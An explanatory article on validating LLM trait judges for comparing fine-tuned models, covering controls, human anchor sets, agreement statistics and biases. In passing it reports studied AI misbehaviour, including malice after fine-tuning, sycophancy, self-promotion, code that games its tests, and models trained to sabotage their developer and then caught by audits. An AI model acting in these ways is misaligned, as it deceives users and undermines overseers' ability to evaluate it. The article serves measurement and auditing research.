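# Positive and negative controls for automated trait judges in comparisons of fine-tuned models

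## Trait judges, fine-tuning comparisons and what a control is for

A trait judge is a language model that uses a rubric to score how strongly a response or transcript from another model shows a given trait, such as malice or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The score for one response is called the trait score. Researchers use trait judges to study fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can change a model's character in unintended ways, and a single experiment can produce more responses than people have time to read. A control is a set of outputs whose trait level the tester already knows or has good reason to presume, so the tester can check the judge's scores against it.

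Suppose a team fine-tunes one base model (here, the model before fine-tuning, usually one that already follows instructions) by two different methods on data full of malicious answers. A malice judge that scores from 0 to 100 gives one resulting model an average of 34 and the other 31. The method behind the 31 may be safer, but the team can't conclude that from these two averages, because they would look the same if it weren't.

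### How the scores come about

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) made a comparison very similar to this one in *Shifting the Gradient*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, on 4,681 examples of malevolent answers while applying one of two defences. Positive preventative steering adds a vector that represents the trait to the model's internal activations during training. Inoculation prompting puts a request for the trait before each training question. The researchers removed the vector or prompt after training, hoping the model had not picked up the trait. The model's average "evil" score was 33.3 with steering, 31.6 with prompting and 91.7 with no defence.

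The scoring protocol comes from Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on persona vectors. The fine-tuned model answers 20 open-ended questions designed to invite the trait, ten times each with random sampling, for a total of 200 responses. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, receives each question and answer with a rubric and must reply with a number from 0 to 100. For "evil", the rubric is whether the response actively seeks to harm, manipulate or cause suffering. The researchers take the judge's 20 most probable reply tokens, keep those that are whole numbers, and average them weighted by probability, instead of using the single number the judge prints. If the judge gives "30" a probability of 60% and "40" a probability of 40%, the trait score is 34. The model's result is the mean score over all 200 responses.

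A separate rubric scores coherence, meaning whether the response is well formed and fits the question, regardless of its morals. It is needed because an incoherent response can get the same trait score as a sensible one. One model in the study had collapsed under an extreme training setting and answered a question about conflicts between groups with a string of disconnected function words. It scored 0 for evil, as did the base model, which gave sensible advice about dialogue. Only their coherence scores differed, with 0 for the collapsed model and 100 for the base model.

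On the same question, one response from the steering-defended model recommended targeting the most vulnerable group first and scored 90. Another, which favoured the majority group while "minimizing impact" on the minority, scored 44, and a third scored 0. An average of 33 therefore describes a mixture of responses, not a model that is mildly malicious throughout. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* reports no mean of this kind and instead counts a response as misaligned when its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. In the comparison by Grant and colleagues, inoculation prompting had the lower mean, but 36% of its responses scored 50 or more, against 30% for steering. A reader who cares about the average would prefer inoculation prompting, while one who counts bad answers would prefer steering, even if the judge's scores are accurate.

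### Four ways the comparison can mislead

The judge may be unable to detect the trait, in which case the figures of 34 and 31 don't measure it. High agreement with people does not rule this out when the trait is rare. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) compared a judge's labels with the researchers' own on 105 responses, and the two agreed on whether the response gave a faithful description in 102 cases. The judge had labelled every response faithful, so it missed all three inaccuracies that the researchers had found. Three cases are too few to show that this judge never catches an inaccuracy, but the 97% agreement is no evidence that it ever does.

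A judge may also respond to something other than the trait. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes a Llama model fine-tuned on about 2,000 encyclopedic answers rewritten with heavy swearing. A judge scored the model's replies from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and gave a profane but harmless reply about the Svalbard seed vault a 10. Switching to another judge and telling it explicitly that profanity was not misalignment reduced the bias but did not remove it. A manual reading of the 75 worst-rated answers found some malicious ones, but far fewer than the scores implied. The fine-tuned model was somewhat worse, but the judge exaggerated the difference.

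Length is another candidate, with more mixed evidence. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found that judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at .87 with word count, compared with .44 for human ratings. Some of that gap is probably due to noise in the human ratings, which had a reliability of only .31. The usual correction for this would raise .44 to about .79. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of judges, found hardly any bias towards longer answers when judges chose between two answers. Whether length matters seems to depend on the question in the rubric.

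A saturated scale is harder to notice. A model that already scores 95 can rise by five points at most, whatever fine-tuning does to it. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, scored 53 traits from 0 to 100 in two open-weight models while steering each trait upwards. All nine "agentic" traits, such as resourcefulness and goal-orientation, averaged at least 70 before any steering. In Qwen3-8B they then gained 3.8 points on average, while general traits of style and disposition gained 21.4. Zeng and colleagues take the agentic traits to be part of how these models work by default, which is plausible, but a judge near the top of its scale would produce small gains too. The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale. Grant and colleagues' two defences scored 1.3 and 2.0 on a milder version of the malicious data, which leaves little room to rank them. A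 101-point scale can also be coarse in practice. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that a judge whose grades cluster on two values offers few distinguishable levels.

The gap could also be due to chance. The steering model's score of 33.3 has a standard error of 2.0 points, which is larger than the 1.7-point gap. Grant and colleagues also ran both defences on a version of the data in capital letters. On the same questions, the prompting model then scored 32.7 and the steering model 32.5. On a separate set of questions, they scored 31.5 and 37.5. The "safer" method thus led by 1.7 points, trailed by 0.2 and led by 6.0. Grant and colleagues sensibly describe the two defences as comparable at these settings. With standard errors this large, a comparison of 200 responses per model would usually detect a true gap only if it were closer to ten points than three. Even that estimate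 is optimistic, because the standard errors cover variation among responses but not between training runs.

Scoring everything again will not correct a judge that measures the wrong thing. *Reliability without Validity* found two judges in production use whose scores were almost perfectly repeatable (test–retest reliability above 0.95) but severely biased towards answers in a particular position in the prompt.

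### Controls and anchor sets

Controls let a tester look for these faults before comparing the models that matter. Four terms recur.

- A *positive control* consists of outputs that show the trait, which a working judge must score high. Example: the answers of a persona-prompted model, a model whose system prompt tells it to show the trait ("You are an evil assistant").
- A *negative control* consists of outputs that lack the trait, or presumably lack it, which a working judge must score low. Example: the base model's answers to the same questions with an ordinary system prompt.
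- A *graded control* consists of outputs at several known or ordered trait levels between the negative and the positive control. Example: the answers of one model that researchers steer towards the trait at six strengths, from none to strong, as Zeng and colleagues did.
- An *anchor set* consists of outputs that people have scored, against which the tester checks the judge's scores. Example: for *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of texts, one of which the judge had scored below 20 for "evil" and the other above 70, and agreed with the judge on 28 and 29 of them.

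None of these is enough alone. A judge that returns 0 for every response passes every negative control. A judge that reacts to swearing passes a positive control in which the evil persona swears, and the tester will discover the problem only if the negative control includes some harmless swearing. A judge with only two usable score levels can separate the extremes perfectly and still be useless for comparing scores of 34 and 31. The anchor pairs in the last example are at least 50 points apart, so they are good evidence that the judge can tell flagrant cases from innocent ones, but very weak evidence that it can detect a gap of three points.

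*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) describes a test with both negative and positive controls for judges that choose between two answers. In the negative controls, the answers are empty or identical, so the judge has no reason to prefer either one. The title refers to the signal that a light sensor gives in complete darkness. In the positive controls, one answer meets one to five more of the task's requirements than the other, and the tester records the smallest gap that the judge detects at least three times in four.

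The tester may also be wrong about the trait level. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* used five kinds of text edit that were meant to leave the correct verdict unchanged. Two failed when people checked them, partly because about one competent reader in three thought that making a reference more precise changes what a sentence claims. Presumed negatives can fail more simply, as when Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) found in *Bloom* that a baseline model promoted itself about as often as one prompted to do so. Validation can also be circular. To build their steering vectors, Grant and colleagues kept a pair of prompted answers only if a judge had scored the evil one at 50 or above and the neutral one below 50. That is reasonable for building vectors, but reusing such pairs to validate the same judge would guarantee a good result.

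### Assay sensitivity

In medicine, the relevant property is called *assay sensitivity*. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of an International Conference on Harmonisation guideline, defines it as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If a new drug and an established drug produce similar results in a trial, either both worked or neither did, and the similarity alone doesn't show which. This is a practical problem because some drugs known to work, including treatments for depression and anxiety, regularly fail to beat a placebo in well-run trials.

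The guideline recommends a trial with three arms where possible: the new drug, a drug already known to work, and a placebo. If the known drug beats the placebo, the trial was capable of detecting an effect, so the new drug's failure to beat the placebo is evidence against it. The guideline's passage on side effects is closest to the case of a trait judge. Someone who argues that a drug does not cause a certain harm because the harm was equally common with the placebo has to know that the trial would have detected the harm if it had occurred. The trial should therefore ordinarily include another drug that does cause the harm. Similarly, a developer who reports that fine-tuning did not make a model more malicious has to know that the test could have detected an increase in malice.

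By this standard, the comparison of the two defences is reasonably sound for large effects. The undefended model, at 91.7, serves as the drug that causes the harm, and it shows that the judge can detect malice that came from fine-tuning. It does not show that the judge can detect a difference of two or three points. Clinical trials address the same problem by setting a margin. Before a trial meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, the investigators decide how much worse they want to be able to rule out.

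The guideline also lets a trial borrow its assay sensitivity from earlier trials if the design, patients and measurements are similar. Much judge validation relies on similar borrowing. Zeng and colleagues used the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b as their judge and compared it with GPT-4.1-mini, which earlier work had checked against human ratings, on three traits in a third model. The two judges produced similar curves. This is fair evidence for those three traits but weak evidence for the other fifty, and Zeng and colleagues claim only that it supports exploratory use.

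Sloppy measurement tends to hide differences, so researchers have less incentive to measure well when they hope to find no difference than when they hope to find one. For example, a team that wants to report that its training method is harmless has little to gain from a more accurate judge.

According to the FDA guideline, a trial that finds one treatment superior has thereby demonstrated its assay sensitivity. This part of the medical reasoning does not carry over to trait judges. In a drug trial, randomisation and blinding make it hard for anything but the treatment to produce the difference. A judge that scores two fine-tuned models differently may be responding to something other than the trait, such as one model swearing more. Trait comparisons therefore need controls whether or not they find a difference.

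### Four views of what the judge must show

Researchers require different evidence before they trust a judge's comparisons: agreement with human labels, separation of known positives from known negatives, a correct response to graded trait levels, or measured error rates that can be used to correct the scores. These requirements are mostly complementary, and many researchers impose more than one. Researchers disagree about whether prompted personas and base models can stand in for fine-tuned models, whether the judge errs equally on the two models being compared, and how small a difference it must be able to detect.

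## The case for human-labelled anchor sets

Anyone can check a thermometer against boiling water, but there is no such reference point for malice or sycophancy. A response is sycophantic if competent readers who understand the word recognise it as such. The rubric in a judge's prompt puts that understanding in writing. Since the judge replaces a panel of human readers, the obvious test is to have both label some of the same responses and compare the results. Readers are also the people a flattering or malicious model affects. If a judge reacts to something that no careful reader can find in the text, it probably shouldn't be called "malice".

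Checking one model against another is cheaper than checking it against people, but it can make a judge look more reliable than it is. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small open-weight judges with human ratings. The judges' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other but only at 0.28 and 0.34 with the human scores. Contreras found a similar pattern when 25 models described their own behaviour in a questionnaire. For "responsiveness" (roughly, adapting to the user and engaging with the request), the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with judges' ratings of their behaviour but only at 0.18 with people's ratings. A team that had validated the questionnaire against judges alone would have thought it worked. The difference between those two correlations was only just significant (p = 0.04), so this evidence is tentative, but Contreras reasonably concludes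 that judges of abstract traits need validation against people.

### Building an anchor set

Raters should see only what the judge sees. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), which used a judge to find errors in scientific hypotheses, the human raters received the judge's exact prompt and couldn't see the judge's labels or each other's. Blinding matters even more for fine-tuned models, because a rater who knows a response came from the model trained on malicious data will more readily find malice in it.

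Each response needs several raters. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) measured the reliability of human ratings with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses. For one rater, it was only .49 to .55. If a single rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

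*k·r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*)

so three raters per response would raise those figures to between .74 and .78.

The responses should also cover the range of trait levels. A random sample from a well-behaved model would contain almost no malice, so the anchor set would hardly test whether the judge can detect it. Contreras chose 300 of 2,500 responses to include all 25 models, all 20 prompts, and the bottom, middle and top thirds of the judges' scores. The 151 raters gave 906 sets of ratings. They saw each trait statement in a randomly chosen forward or reversed wording, so that a habit of agreeing with statements would not push the scores in one direction. Contreras notes that this sampling deliberately widens the range of scores, which affects any agreement figure calculated from the sample.

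Testers should keep the individual ratings, because disagreement among raters limits how closely any judge can match them. Contreras's raters agreed only modestly on single responses, with ICCs from .18 to .43. Even when averaged over each model's responses, the human ratings of "deference" had a reliability of only .31. A perfect judge should therefore correlate with them at only about .56, the square root of .31. The judges correlated at .25. With only the averages, nobody could tell how much of the gap between .25 and a perfect correlation was due to the raters.

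Combining several ratings into one label also requires choosing a rule. *Tiny Moves* counted an error only if both annotators had flagged it independently. Under this strict consensus rule, a judge that flags as many errors as either annotator did will tend to look oversensitive.

### What each agreement statistic misses

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports several agreement statistics because each can miss a failure that another would reveal.

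| Statistic | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | How closely the judge's scores follow a straight-line relation to human scores | A constant offset or a compressed scale |
| Spearman correlation | How similarly the judge and people rank the responses | Offsets, compression and the size of the gaps between responses |
| Mean absolute error | The average distance between the judge's score and the human score | Whether the judge scores too high or too low |
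| Cohen's kappa | Agreement on categories, beyond what chance would produce | Whether a disagreement is slight or severe, unless the tester weights it |
| ICC among human raters | The reliability of the human reference | Anything about the judge |

Cohen's kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, one judge labelled all 105 responses faithful and agreed with people on 102 of them. Because the judge always gave the same label, the agreement expected by chance is also 102 out of 105, so kappa is zero despite 97% observed agreement.

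On a graded scale, ordinary kappa penalises a near miss as much as a complete reversal, while quadratic weighting makes the penalty grow with the square of the distance between the two grades. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used quadratic weighting for its one graded score and found a judge–human kappa of 0.84, within the range of 0.74 to 0.90 for pairs of human experts. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses human agreement to set a pass mark. After a first step based on correlation, it calls a judge human-like if its kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801. The judges that passed scored between 0.781 and 0.816.

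A constant offset between judge and human scores is easy to overlook because it does not affect their correlation. The two judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* scored responses 23.0 and 9.5 points higher than people did on average. When a team compares two models by subtracting one mean score from the other, an offset cancels if it is the same for both models. It matters if the team instead counts responses above a threshold, or if the offset differs between models. It may have differed in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), where the judge exceeded the human average by 0.33 for GPT outputs and 0.15 for Claude outputs, though the difference was not significant.

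A compressed scale is worse for comparisons. If a judge's score rises by five points whenever the human score rises by ten, the Pearson correlation can be 1, yet the judge halves every difference between models.

### Three validations of trait judges

Gupta and colleagues' tool, Bloom, writes test scenarios for a chosen behaviour, runs a model through them and has a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. After settling the judge's instructions, they hand-labelled 40 transcripts from across the range of scores, covering 12 behaviours that included blackmail, sycophancy and self-promotion. They then compared 11 judge models with the human labels. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

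When the researchers grouped the scores into low, medium and high, Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. The few serious disagreements involved cases such as technical jargon or borderline behaviour, and the researchers found no systematic error. They had refined the judge's prompts around the two Claude models' mistakes, which they say is probably part of the reason those models did best.

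Forty transcripts give only a rough estimate of the correlation. Fisher's approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.75 to 0.92 for Opus 4.1, whose correlation was 0.86, and about 0.57 to 0.86 for Sonnet 4.5. Each behaviour also had only three or four transcripts on average, so the result is decent evidence that Opus 4.1 can judge a mixture of behaviours, but very little evidence of how well it judges sycophancy in particular.

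Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, tested judges more thoroughly on each trait. They steered a model towards or away from ten personality traits, such as "outgoing" and "careless", and collected 20 responses per trait by asking five questions at four steering strengths. Three experts with a background in personality psychology rated every response from 1 to 5 without seeing the steering strength or each other's scores. The correlation between GPT-4.1-mini's ratings and the experts' average rating was at least 0.88 for every trait and averaged 0.91 across traits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a judge from another company, also averaged 0.91.

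This study also rules out a large offset. Both judges had a mean score of 3.28, compared with 3.29 for the experts, and neither judge's mean differed from the experts' by more than 0.08 on any trait. But the sample for each trait is small, and a correlation of 0.91 from 20 responses has an approximate interval of 0.78 to 0.96.

However, the steering strengths made the judges' task easier. They ran from −1, which suppresses a trait, to +2, which strongly amplifies it. In a separate test at the same four strengths, GPT-4.1-mini's score for carelessness went from 0.7 to 96.2 out of 100. Almost any competent judge would rank responses that far apart correctly. GPT-4.1-mini's scores correlated least with the experts' for "dependable" and "self-interested", the two traits that steering had moved least in that test. That is consistent with wide gaps helping the judge, but the correlations differ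 too little to prove it.

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) used pairwise comparisons instead of ratings. Three annotators saw 60 pairs of responses, ten for each of six personas, and chose the response in each pair that showed more of the trait. Their choices matched GPT-4.1-mini's scores 92.8% of the time on average, ranging from 86.7% for "evil" to 100% for "passionate". The researchers randomised the order and used only responses with coherence scores of at least 80, so that annotators could not just pick out the garbled one.

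But the researchers had also chosen the pairs using the judge's own trait scores, with one response above 80 and the other between 10 and 30, so the study didn't test any pairs less than 50 points apart. Even with gaps that large, the annotators disagreed with the judge in four of their 30 decisions about evil.

### When the reference is a questionnaire

All three validations use readers' impressions as the ground truth. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses participants' own answers to the BFI-10, a short validated questionnaire that measures the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The study paired these answers with interview transcripts from 518 adults, each with about 15 minutes of speech on subjects such as daily activities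 and difficult experiences.

GPT-4.1-mini estimated each trait from the transcripts on a scale from 1 to 5. Its best correlation with the questionnaire was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and its correlation for extraversion was 0.04. Asking it to reason step by step did not help. Its average error for conscientiousness and agreeableness was more than 1.2 points. Fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, did better on most traits and had average errors below one point, but no method reached a correlation of 0.26. By contrast, the same judge model agreed with experts at 0.91 in *PERSONA*.

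A defender of anchor sets can fairly reply that the tasks differ. Feng and colleagues' questions were meant to bring out personality, and their steering made the responses express it. A firefighter's account of his first big incident may reveal very little about how agreeable he is, and the questionnaire records how he sees himself. The low correlations therefore don't show that GPT-4.1-mini rates text differently than a person would.

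This reply limits the judge's score to a claim about the text. A team that calls a fine-tuned model "more malicious" usually means that the model tends to behave more maliciously, including on questions it has not yet answered. A judge's agreement with human readers about 200 responses doesn't establish that. Language models also have no equivalent of the BFI-10 that could. Contreras wrote a questionnaire about the behaviour of language models, and the models' answers correlated with human ratings of their behaviour at only .09 on average. Human readers remain the best available reference, partly because there is no good alternative.

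### Wide anchor sets and narrow comparisons

The most serious problem for the view is that a correlation depends on the sample as well as the judge. Suppose each of the judge's scores is the true trait level plus a random error whose variance is the same at every level. A Pearson correlation of 0.86 then means that 74% of the variance in the scores (0.86 squared) comes from the trait and 26% from error.

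Now suppose that the tester applies the same judge to responses whose trait levels have only a quarter of the original spread, measured by their standard deviation. The variance due to the trait falls to a sixteenth, from 74 units to 4.6, while the error remains at 26. The trait now accounts for only 15% of the variance, and the correlation drops to the square root of 0.15, or about 0.39. The general formula is

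*r*′ = *u·r* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²·*r*²)

where *u* is the new spread divided by the old one. At half the spread, the correlation would be 0.64, and at a tenth it would be 0.17. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. The judge itself is exactly as good as before.

Bloom's figure of 0.86 is a rank correlation, so this calculation illustrates the problem and does not predict how Opus 4.1 would perform on a narrower sample. Assuming equal errors may also be optimistic, because Opus 4.1 agreed with the human labels less consistently in the middle of the scale, where many fine-tuned models with a mild version of a trait will produce responses.

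The spread may well shrink this much when two similar models both give mildly sycophantic answers, but it doesn't always. In the comparison by Grant and colleagues, the two defended models' averages were close, but their individual responses still varied widely. A judge that is unreliable on single responses may still rank two models correctly, because random errors mostly cancel over 200 responses. Systematic errors, such as scoring profanity as malice, remain in the averages. A correlation across individual responses therefore can't show whether the judge would order two close averages as people would.

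*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that correlations between automatic summarization metrics and human judgements became very low for systems of similar quality. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) reports that the correlation for ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary, is close to zero for systems with such similar scores. It argues that high correlations usually reflect a metric's ability to distinguish systems that differ greatly in quality. Modern trait judges are far more capable than ROUGE-1 and may do better, but this still has to be tested on similar models.

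A single extreme model can hide a judge's failure to rank the other models correctly. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) warns that outliers can inflate a Pearson correlation arbitrarily. For example, the judge's averages in Grant and colleagues were 91.7 with no defence, 33.3 with steering and 31.6 with prompting. If human raters had produced the same three numbers but with the two defences swapped, the judge would have ranked the defences in the wrong order, and its correlation with the human ratings would still be above 0.99.

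### Sampling near the levels to be compared

Supporters of anchor sets have a good answer, which is to collect human labels on outputs from the models being compared. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* recommends asking people to compare the outputs of similar systems, instead of rating the outputs of many systems of varied quality. For two fine-tuned models, a tester could pair their answers to the same questions, hide which model wrote which, and ask several readers to choose the more malicious answer in each pair. The tester would then check how often the judge scores the same answer as more malicious.

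This takes a lot of labelling. If the judge's true agreement with the readers on such close pairs were 60%, the tester would need about 200 pairs for an 80% chance of distinguishing that from coin-flipping. Range restriction also makes the readers' own ratings less reliable. Suppose that half the variance in one reader's ratings reflects real differences between responses, as in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*. If the spread in trait levels were a quarter as wide, that share would fall to about 6%, and the tester would have to average the ratings of 16 readers per response to bring it back to half. Some of the low correlations in summarisation may also be due to having too few human judgements to tell the closest systems apart.

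Two hundred blind pairs, each with several readers, are already a modest human comparison of the two models. A team making a single comparison may do best to use the readers' verdict directly, without the judge, and *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* advises researchers to put more effort into human evaluation when they compare systems. The labels become more worthwhile if the team expects to compare dozens of similar models or also uses them to correct the judge's scores. Even then, labels from one pair of models support the judge's use on the next pair only if the new models show the trait in much the same way.

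## The case for prompted positives and base-model negatives

Nobody knows exactly how sycophantic a fine-tuned model is, but it is easy to make a model sycophantic on purpose. A tester can ask the base model the same questions with and without a prompt telling it to flatter its users. The tester still won't know exactly how sycophantic either set of answers is, only that the prompted set should be more so. That is enough for a useful test, because a judge that can't tell the two sets apart is unlikely to rank two fine-tuned models correctly.

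Psychologists call this known-groups validation. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how Thurstone and Chave tested a questionnaire on attitudes to the church by comparing church members with people who didn't attend. People can attend church without having a favourable attitude to it, so the expected difference in scores could not prove that the questionnaire worked. But similar scores would have been strong evidence against it.

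Cronbach and Meehl expected only a rough match between scores and groups. They thought too close a match would also be a bad sign, because the groups should overlap. A trait judge's scores should overlap too, because a model with a flattering persona sometimes gives an ordinary answer and a base model sometimes flatters. If a judge separates the two perfectly, it may be responding to a giveaway, such as a phrase the persona often repeats.

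They also doubted that human ratings should always be the final standard. In one example, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. A test that disagreed with this rating would not obviously be wrong. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, make a similar argument about emotional support, where they estimate that agreement between human raters reaches a correlation of about 0.45 at most. As one substitute for human ratings, they built artificial models whose ranking could be predicted from theory, and their scoring system confirmed 13 of 16 predictions. They don't claim that this replaces having people apply the same rubric.

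### Bloom's ten quirks

Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom in this way in December 2025. They took ten quirks from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, including flattery, deferring to users, defending the moral worth of inanimate objects, and writing code that games its tests. For each quirk, they described the behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4's system prompt and used the same model without the description as the negative control. When they already knew Sonnet 4 had the quirk, they used the older Sonnet 3.7 instead.

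Bloom then ran its usual test for each quirk, with another model playing the user. The researchers hid the persona's instructions from both the simulated user and the judge. They ran 50 conversations with each model, three times with example transcripts of the quirk and three times without, for a total of 600 conversations per quirk. Their hand-labelled set had three or four transcripts per behaviour. Prompted controls take less work to produce because nobody has to label them.

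The prompted model had a clearly higher share of conversations scoring 7 or more out of 10 on nine of the ten quirks, and the example transcripts made no noticeable difference. According to a chart published by Anthropic, the share rose from almost nothing to about 70% for defending objects and about 44% for deferring to users.

The exception was self-promotion. With example transcripts, the baseline scored 7 or more in about 65% of conversations and the prompted model in about 57%. The researchers read the transcripts and confirmed that the baseline did promote itself, so the judge had apparently been right. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reported that an earlier Anthropic agent also had trouble evaluating self-promotion. A boastful baseline may be part of the reason.

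Even the controls that worked were not pure examples of a trait or its absence. According to an automated summary of the "contextual optimism" results, only 24% of the prompted model's conversations scored from 7 to 9, while 60% scored 3 or below. According to another summary, 40% of the baseline's conversations in the emotional bonding test showed concerning levels of emotional engagement. This did not invalidate the test, which required only that the prompted model score higher overall.

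A more serious limitation is that Gupta and colleagues gave the persona and the evaluation the same description of the quirk, word for word. The judge therefore checked for exactly the behavior the persona was told to show. If the description captured flattery badly, the persona and the judge would both follow it, and the control would still pass. People reading the transcripts could notice the mistake, so an anchor set is still needed alongside prompted controls.

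### What a control tests

In a further experiment, Gupta and colleagues took 50 scenarios for each of three quirks and had four models play the user, keeping the scenarios, the models under test and the judge (Claude Opus 4.1) the same. One quirk was "increasing pep", in which the model becomes more energetic as the conversation goes on. The prompted model's average score was about 6 points above the baseline's with three of the simulated users but only 1 point above it with GPT-5.

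GPT-5 had barely drawn out the quirk, so the judge had little to detect, but someone who saw only the 1-point gap might have blamed the judge. Similarly, when a team compares two fine-tuned models, both will look harmless if the simulated user rarely provokes the trait. A control can reveal this problem if it uses the same scenarios and simulated user as the real comparison, whereas a control made of ready-made transcripts tests only the judge.

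*Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a system for search and recommendation, argues that a validation applies to one combination of judge model, version, prompt, rubric, scale, sampling settings and threshold. In a test like Bloom's, the scenarios and the simulated user belong on that list too. Testers who change any of these should run the controls again. They may have to do so even if they change nothing, because companies can alter a hosted model without giving it a new version number, as *Reliability without Validity* notes. Companies also retire models, and by May 2026 Huang and colleagues could no longer reach Claude 3 Opus or Claude 3.5 Sonnet through Anthropic's interface.

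Drug screeners deal with drift by putting controls on every plate of samples. In *Effective drug combinations in breast, colon and pancreatic cancer cells*, each plate had 126 wells with only the solvent and 20 wells for each of two positive-control drugs. A team that scores thousands of responses could likewise mix controls into every batch.

Known groups can also test an entire audit, including the people who conduct it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues had a person and an automated agent examine three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign ones. The auditors identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. The result is encouraging, but with only five models, coin tosses would get every one right one time in 32. These positives were trained, as were the 14 hidden behaviours in the *AuditBench*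 (2026) versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Whether prompted positives resemble fine-tuned models closely enough is a separate question.

### Blinding and earlier scores

If the judge can see a system prompt that tells a model to flatter its users, a high score for flattery may reflect the prompt rather than the reply. *The Severance Problem* (2026) hid the prompting condition from its judge because knowing the system prompt could have biased the judge towards responses written under particular prompts. The reply can also reveal the persona. A model with an evil persona may begin "As an evil assistant", and a judge that only recognises this phrase will pass the test. Testers should remove such phrases or exclude those replies.

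Earlier scores can also leak into the judge's prompt, for example when a second judge checks the first one's work or when a team rescores old responses and leaves the previous results in the file. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They had eight judge models repeatedly score 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5. In one condition, the judge saw only the task, the answer and the rubric. In another, the prompt included a note presenting the answer as a revision, with an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers had drawn that score at random from below the pass mark of 4, so it carried no information about the answer.

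Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the note. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Only Llama-3.1-8B, with a drop of 0.01, showed no clear effect. A drop of 0.71 on this scale corresponds to 14 points out of 100, while the two defences that Grant and colleagues compared were 1.7 points apart. The effect on a trait judge could be smaller or larger, but a leak that affected only one of two models could easily create a difference between their scores.

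Telling the judge to ignore the note did not reliably help. On one summary, GPT-4.1's score dropped by 0.43 points with no warning, 0.46 with a warning, and 0.63 when the judge had to reason step by step. On a different task, sorting message campaigns into three categories, the warning prevented the average loss of accuracy. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave such irrelevant information out of the prompt.

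The experiment used only low earlier scores, so it doesn't show that a high score would pull the next one up. The note also contained more than the score. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 without a note and 4.36 with the full note, and changing the earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 made hardly any difference.

### Choosing harder negatives

A base model's answers are an easy negative control because they are usually polite, helpful and harmless. A malice judge that actually measures unpleasantness would pass this control, so the tester also needs negatives that are unpleasant without being malicious, such as harmless swearing.

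Essay marking provides some evidence that scores on one trait leak into scores on another, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined the correlation that remained between a judge's scores on different traits after a statistical model had accounted for overall essay quality. This correlation averaged .26 and ranged from .15 to .49 across judges. But these figures depend heavily on the analysis. For the same human raters, the correlation ranged from .00 to .26 in one analysis and from .36 to .59 in another. The study therefore shows that leakage is common enough to be worth testing for, but not that it is worse in judges than in people.

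Personas built for different traits can serve as negatives for each other. With Bloom's ten quirks, a tester could score every prompted model for all ten traits, which would give 100 averages. The ten that match a persona with its own trait should be high, and the other 90 should mostly be close to the baseline. Some of those 90 could be high for legitimate reasons. For example, a persona that cultivates an emotional bond with users may well flatter them, so a tester should read the transcripts before concluding that the judge is wrong.

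The most informative negative controls are usually examples that closely resemble the trait without showing it. For sycophancy, the tester might use a model that agrees with users who are right. For malice, the tester could use a villain's speech in a story the user requested, and for increasing pep, a model that is lively from the start.

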